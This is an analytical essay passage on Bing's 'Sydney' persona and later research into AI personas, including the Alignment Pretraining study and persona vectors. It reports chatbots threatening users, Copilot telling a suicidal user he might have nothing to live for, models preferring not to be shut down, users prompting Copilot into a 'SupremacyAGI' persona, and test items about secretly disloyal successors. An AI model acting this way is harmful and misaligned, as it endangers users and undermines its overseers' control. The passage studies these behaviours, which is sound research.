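One commenter proposed a more concrete mechanism, in which part of a network might produce good behaviour when some internal quantity is positive and bad behaviour when it is negative. If the quantity is always positive during training, RLHF would strengthen this circuit without correcting what it does when the quantity is negative. The commenter had checked parts of this idea. Some neurons in a small GPT-2 model normally take slightly negative values, but a carefully chosen prompt can push them above zero. A simple game-playing agent also became incompetent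 when one of its inputs moved far from its training value. Another commenter pointed out that a waluigi in Nardo's sense would have to be competent at the wrong thing, not just incompetent.

Nardo cited as evidence a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic. They had language models write large sets of test questions, then measured how often models of different sizes, with different amounts of RLHF, gave particular answers. Many of the worrying answers, such as stating a preference not to be shut down, generally became more common with both size and RLHF. As one LessWrong commenter stressed, the models gave these answers while playing an assistant character. The results are relevant to Sydney telling Roose it wanted to be free, but much less relevant to its quarrel over cinema times.

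janus doubted whether the model with "0 steps of RLHF" was a base model at all, since it might already have had fine-tuning to imitate a helpful, honest assistant. If so, the results could still show what further RLHF added, but not what text prediction alone produces.

The same tests found that large models also tended to repeat users' opinions back to them, which was puzzling because Sydney was famous for doing the opposite. A commenter replied that the largest model without RLHF repeated users' opinions only about 75 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50, and that Sydney was reasonably polite until someone started an argument.

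Nardo's other evidence was *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post janus wrote while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Nardo took it to show that RLHF makes attractors larger and harder to leave. The post describes text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model whose outputs were far more confident and less varied than its base model's. The post's title originally ended "due to RLHF", but janus then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had used a "similar but slightly different" method, which amounted to supervised fine-tuning on text that people had written or had given the top rating.

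RLHF may still have played an indirect part. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, told janus that the rated samples used to train text-davinci-002 came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their behavior.

A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compares the models by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. In these early experiments, text-davinci-002 had collapsed more than text-davinci-003, even though only text-davinci-003 had RLHF. But a commenter on that post, judging from samples, thought text-davinci-003 was the least varied of all. gwern's later overview, *Generative AI mode collapse*, treats lost variety as a side effect of both RLHF and instruction-tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on examples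 of following instructions. So the effect janus described seems real, but it is poor evidence against RLHF in particular.

This point may not matter for Sydney. If gwern is right, Microsoft released Bing Chat with little or no RLHF, so it isn't an example of RLHF failing. The critic who asked Nardo for a causal path made the same argument and added that Bing might have turned hostile because it was *more* of a pure simulator than ChatGPT.

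### Sydney as an argument for RLHF

Oliver Habryka went further and used Sydney as evidence of how much RLHF achieves. He was responding to a post by Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method at OpenAI and was answering the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI by making models more useful. Christiano thought RLHF had mattered little commercially so far, because imitation learning (training on examples of good answers) "works nearly as well". Habryka objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and the hugely successful ChatGPT. Christiano replied that he had seen only modest differences between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and that a ChatGPT trained on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

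Sydney then looked like a test of that claim. Habryka, citing gwern's guesses, argued that Microsoft had spent a few months on the next best method after RLHF and ended up with an "economically unviable" product. He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

Another commenter agreed that Microsoft had trained Sydney poorly but blamed the quality of the training work. Neither text-davinci-002 nor the early-2022 version of Google's chatbot LaMDA had RLHF, and neither showed Sydney's repetition. Christiano's comparison also left out the effect of Bing's live search. Habryka was somewhat sceptical but granted that poor data was a plausible cause. He offered to bet that if Microsoft relied on supervised training alone, Bing would keep failing in substantially worse ways than ChatGPT.

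Parakhin's mention of "RLHFed models" fits Habryka's prediction. But Microsoft had also shortened conversations and rewritten the instructions by then, so we can't tell from Bing's calmer behaviour afterwards how much RLHF contributed. The comparison with text-davinci-002 also fits poorly with the simplest form of gwern's explanation. That model had no RLHF and never became notorious for threatening people, though it had no search engine and far fewer people tried to have long conversations with it.

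## Has later evidence borne out these readings of Sydney?

In the thread where he argued that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, gwern also predicted that Microsoft would be unable to get rid of Sydney in later models because so many people had written about it. "To a language model, Sydney is now as real as President Biden," he wrote. He returned to the prediction a year and a half later in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* and thought that events were confirming it.

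gwern expected the persona to survive in two ways. A chatbot that searches the web can find articles about Sydney and, with these in its input, may continue in the same voice, even if its developer has deleted every mention of Sydney from the training data. A later model can also learn the character in training, from all the articles, tweets and forum comments about it. gwern thought a little text would be enough for this, because Bing would hardly have produced the behaviour unless it was already fairly likely.

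The comparison with Biden points to a weakness in the prediction, because any large model can imitate Biden when asked, but none does so by default. Likewise, a model that plays Sydney on request has only learned about a famous character. It would be more interesting, and relevant to janus's claim of an attractor, if models slipped into the character when nobody had mentioned it.

### Copilot, Llama and "I hate Kevin Roose"

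Microsoft renamed Bing Chat to Copilot in late 2023. The following February, users posted replies that looked like a relapse, and *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) described several. One user, who claimed to have PTSD, asked Copilot to leave out emojis because they caused "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, used three more, and wrote "I don't care if you live or die." Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked it whether he should "end it all". It replied that he had a lot to live for, then added "Or maybe I'm wrong", suggested that he might have nothing to live for, and finished with a devil emoji.

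Microsoft said users had crafted these prompts to get past its safety systems. Fraser replied that there was nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about his. The emoji request looks like a trap but doesn't ask for cruelty, so it was a poke in janus's terms.

The emoji exchange can be explained without Sydney. After the first forbidden emoji, the assistant in the conversation could be clumsy, but by the fourth it seems more like a cruel one, and a model that predicts text will continue the conversation accordingly. This supports the general idea of a simulated character more than it supports gwern's prediction.

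The character also differs from Sydney in an important way, because Copilot told the user it had no emotions, whereas Sydney constantly professed them. The one similarity is to a case on Hubinger's 2023 list, in which Bing said it did not care if the user was "dead or alive". But Copilot was the same product under a new name, and Microsoft may have reused models or data, so the similarity need not have come from press coverage. Gwern himself thought Copilot's behaviour might be "downstream of the MS Sydney chats".

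Users plainly created another Copilot persona that month. According to The Daily Dot's *‘I can unleash my army of cyborgs’* (2024), they told Copilot that its name was SupremacyAGI and that the law required humans to worship it, and it responded with threats. *Microsoft Copilot has alternate ‘god-like’ persona* reports that Microsoft called this "an exploit, not a feature".

In a follow-up reposted by tuzarapost as *Users Say Microsoft's AI Has Alternate Personality As Godlike AGI*, the news site Futurism reported that the original prompt had stopped working, but that the question "Who is SupremacyAGI?" still got a description of an all-powerful being. Copilot then called its answer "a playful exploration, not a factual account". Copilot could search the web, where people were by then discussing SupremacyAGI, so this may be a small example of gwern's search loop, although it still depended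 on someone typing the name.

The samples that most impressed gwern came in August 2024 from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta had just released. He had expected it to imitate Sydney well because Meta had gathered a huge amount of web text, a model of that size memorises a lot, and nobody had tuned this version to act as an assistant. He also wrote that users could get a Sydney from it "by name". The samples therefore support his claim that web text would preserve the character, but give little evidence about whether a model would adopt it unasked.

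Roose returned to the subject that month in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024). For months after his Sydney story, readers had sent him screenshots of chatbots that seemed hostile to him. In the best-known example, which Longreads quotes, a user asked a version of Meta's Llama 3 "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" and got several angry paragraphs ending "I hate Kevin Roose." Roose theorized that AI systems had learned from the coverage to associate him with the end of a prominent chatbot, and so "saw me as a threat".

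The question doesn't mention Sydney, and Llama has no connection with Microsoft, so this is better evidence for gwern's reading than the imitations. But the question is about a chatbot's feelings toward a man known in this context mainly for upsetting a chatbot, and the words "these days" suggest a history between them. The reply also didn't come from a chatbot calling itself Sydney. A model that has learned the story could continue it as expected without having any tendency to threaten users who ask ordinary questions.

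Web developer Baldur Bjarnason suggests a simpler explanation in *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end*, that the reply merely reflects what people on the internet say about Roose. He offers no count of such comments, and general dislike of a columnist would not explain why chatbots in particular seemed to resent him. He also describes how Roose consulted researchers who study strings of text that sway a chatbot's recommendations, and later got a reply beginning "I love Kevin Roose!" If hostility disappears that easily, it was probably a response to the text about Roose in the model's input or training rather than a lasting grudge.

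The character seems not to have reappeared in ordinary use. Roose wrote about a year after his first conversation with Sydney, in an article The Nightly ran as *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, that he had tested dozens of chatbots in the hope of finding something like it and that "nothing has come close". He found the leading chatbots bland and obsequious.

gwern's updated prediction allows for this. He expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to contain strong Sydney personas that would be hard to bring out, and thought people would dismiss any that appeared as products of the prompt. They might be right to. If a persona appears only after elaborate prompting, and its absence counts as successful hiding, outsiders have no way to show that the prediction is wrong.

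Base models would allow a fairer test. An experimenter could give Bing's rules, with the name Sydney replaced, to base models whose training text ends before February 2023 and to models of similar size with later text. If only the later models produced the wounded, accusing character, the coverage of Sydney would be the likely cause. If the earlier models produced it too, the character would not depend on that coverage, which is closer to what janus believed. Testing gwern's further prediction, that Sydney should be stronger in Llama 4 because that model could also learn from screenshots, would not distinguish between these possibilities.

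### Does reading about bad AIs make a model worse?

A more general version of gwern's idea is easier to test. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch, varying the material about AI in the training text. They credit essays by janus and nostalgebraist, among others, with prompting the work. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

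The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, which removed 9.3 per cent of the main training data. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. One model's documents showed AIs misbehaving when the stakes were high, and the other's showed them behaving well, often after considering misbehaving.

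The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents had covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to other situations. The table gives the share of bad choices.

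| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good AIs | 9% | 6% |

The stories of bad AIs had a surprisingly small effect, raising the rate by six points on questions close to the stories and not at all on the others. With these stories, the model did about as badly as if it had chosen at random, which would give 50 per cent. The stories of good AIs worked much better, and their effect carried over to the other questions.

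The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm, because it chose badly less often on both sets. But filtering removed nearly all discussion of AI, good and bad, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the bad stories. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, so the researchers trained only one model of each kind and couldn't measure how much the results would vary between runs.

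They then gave all four models the same further training as assistants, first on sample conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model given good stories. The model given bad stories now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. But when they added the bad stories only near the end of the main training, some of the harm persisted.

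The study supports the mechanism gwern proposed, but gives little reason to think that the coverage of one chatbot was enough to trigger it. Text about AI can influence how a model plays an assistant, and the influence can outlast some later training. But the synthetic documents made up about 1 per cent of everything the models trained on, which must be far more than Sydney's share of the web, and even this much bad material had modest effects. Choosing between two written options is also very different from quarrelling with a user.

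### The assistant as a character

In *the void* (2025), nostalgebraist argues that stories about AI can affect a model because developers asked base models to play an assistant without saying much about who the assistant was. The model has to fill in the rest from what its training text says about AI, including science fiction, safety researchers' warnings and, by now, transcripts of earlier chatbots. This is close to janus's account of Bing, but janus emphasised what the rules implied, while nostalgebraist emphasises how much developers left out.

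A commenter on the essay objected that post-training, all the training after text prediction, "massively" swamps whatever a model picked up from such text. Suppose a base model favours a good persona over a bad one by 9 to 1, and more stories about bad AIs reduce this to 4 to 1. If post-training multiplies the odds by 10,000, they become 90,000 to 1 without the extra stories and 40,000 to 1 with them, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. But post-training cannot shift the odds between personas that behave alike during it, as Nardo's critic pointed out about the secret rebel.

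This may be why the differences persisted in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Their post-training included safety examples about toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test questions were mostly about deception and the pursuit of power. They did not try post-training aimed at those behaviours, or the heavier reinforcement learning that leading companies use, so the commenter could still be right about commercial models. But if gwern is right that Microsoft used little or no RLHF, Bing had less post-training than most models to override such differences.

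Anthropic's persona selection model (2026) resembles Scott Alexander's account of ChatGPT, in that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters a network has learned from text. *LLMs roleplay characters* adds that today's models are trained on plenty of text about how language models behave, and cites some evidence that they behave as that text describes. It describes Anthropic's assistant as "an extremely specific guy" whose preferences, and even invented memories, are consistent. For example, Claude boasts of having met gwern but not the bodybuilder Ronnie Coleman.

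That fits janus's observation that a trained model's character can be distinctive and stable across conversations. It also suggests why Sydney has not become the default. Most AI assistants that people have written about since 2023 are polite. *What is the base model simulation of human AI assistant* contains samples in which a base model imitates assistants described in its training data. In one, a user threatens to bomb Switzerland if "Claude-5" lies again, and the reply is "I really cannot comment on that." This is only one sample, but the character is much more like a press officer than like Sydney.

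Other researchers have looked for such traits inside the network. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, prompted models to show a trait such as malice and then to show its opposite. They averaged the network's internal activity for each and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction for the trait. Adding the direction for malice to a model's activity made its answers more malicious, and fine-tuning that made a model malicious also shifted its activity in that direction. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion weights.

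The work gives some support to janus's view that one can study a character as a real property of a model, though it uses a measurement instead of janus's long conversations. Someone with access to Bing's network could have taken the same measurement with and without Microsoft's rules.

A case from OpenAI shows how a trait can spread from one persona to a whole model. Pollak's *All the demons hiding in your AIs* reports that ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and that the system scoring its replies during training rewarded metaphors about creatures too highly. The model began mentioning goblins even when nobody had chosen that personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty rewards, and told its coding model never to mention goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless they were relevant. This is good evidence that training can produce an odd habit that appears under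 many prompts, as janus believed had happened with Sydney. But this habit came from a scoring error, not from what the model had read about AI. The case is also a real example of the inference janus drew from Bing's rules, that a ban suggests the model was already doing what it forbids. OpenAI added its rule because the model kept talking about goblins.

None of this makes a character easy to control. Tice and colleagues found that their good stories did not protect models against emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly unsafe data makes a model misbehave broadly. nostalgebraist has also become less sure that the assistant is one consistent character. His 2026 piece in gwern's *'AI mode collapse' directory* is titled *LLM Assistant Personas Seem Increasingly Incoherent (Some Subjective Observations)*.

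### janus after Sydney

janus went on studying models through long conversation. *A Conversation With Anima Labs, Part I* (2026) records a meeting in November 2025 with janus and colleagues at Anima Labs, a nonprofit institute close to a community of researchers known as "the borgs". The approach has also spread beyond them. Kulveit, in *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology*, divides a chatbot into a surface layer, a character layer and a predictive layer underneath, and bases this mainly on experience of talking to models. He says that he uses human psychological terms deliberately where they give useful intuitions, and that he is aiming for a different balance from janus.

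Bjarnason calls it a "category error" to treat language models as thinking entities, because he sees them as statistics about language "wrapped up in an anthropomorphic simulation". This is an objection to Roose's talk of chatbots that saw him as a threat. It is a weaker objection to janus's claim about an attractor, since a statistical model can have tendencies.

In *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist*, on LessWrong, a critic says people are "really hardwired to see faces and personhood where it is not" and worries that those who study models by immersion, as Jane Goodall studied chimpanzees, may end up with a warped sense of how meaningful the outputs are. The critic formed this suspicion partly from an exchange with janus and puts the evidence at "n=1.5", but accepts that immersion can also teach things that are hard to learn otherwise.

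Such judgements can depend a lot on the observer. janus has described Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, as close to aligned, while Gwern lists it among the models with "Sydney-like" personas, a group that includes both chatbots that threaten people and chatbots that spontaneously bring up their own training. Both descriptions could be true, since a model that keeps talking about its own nature may still mean well. But if bringing up its own training is enough to make a chatbot Sydney-like, finding more such chatbots is weak evidence that Sydney came back.
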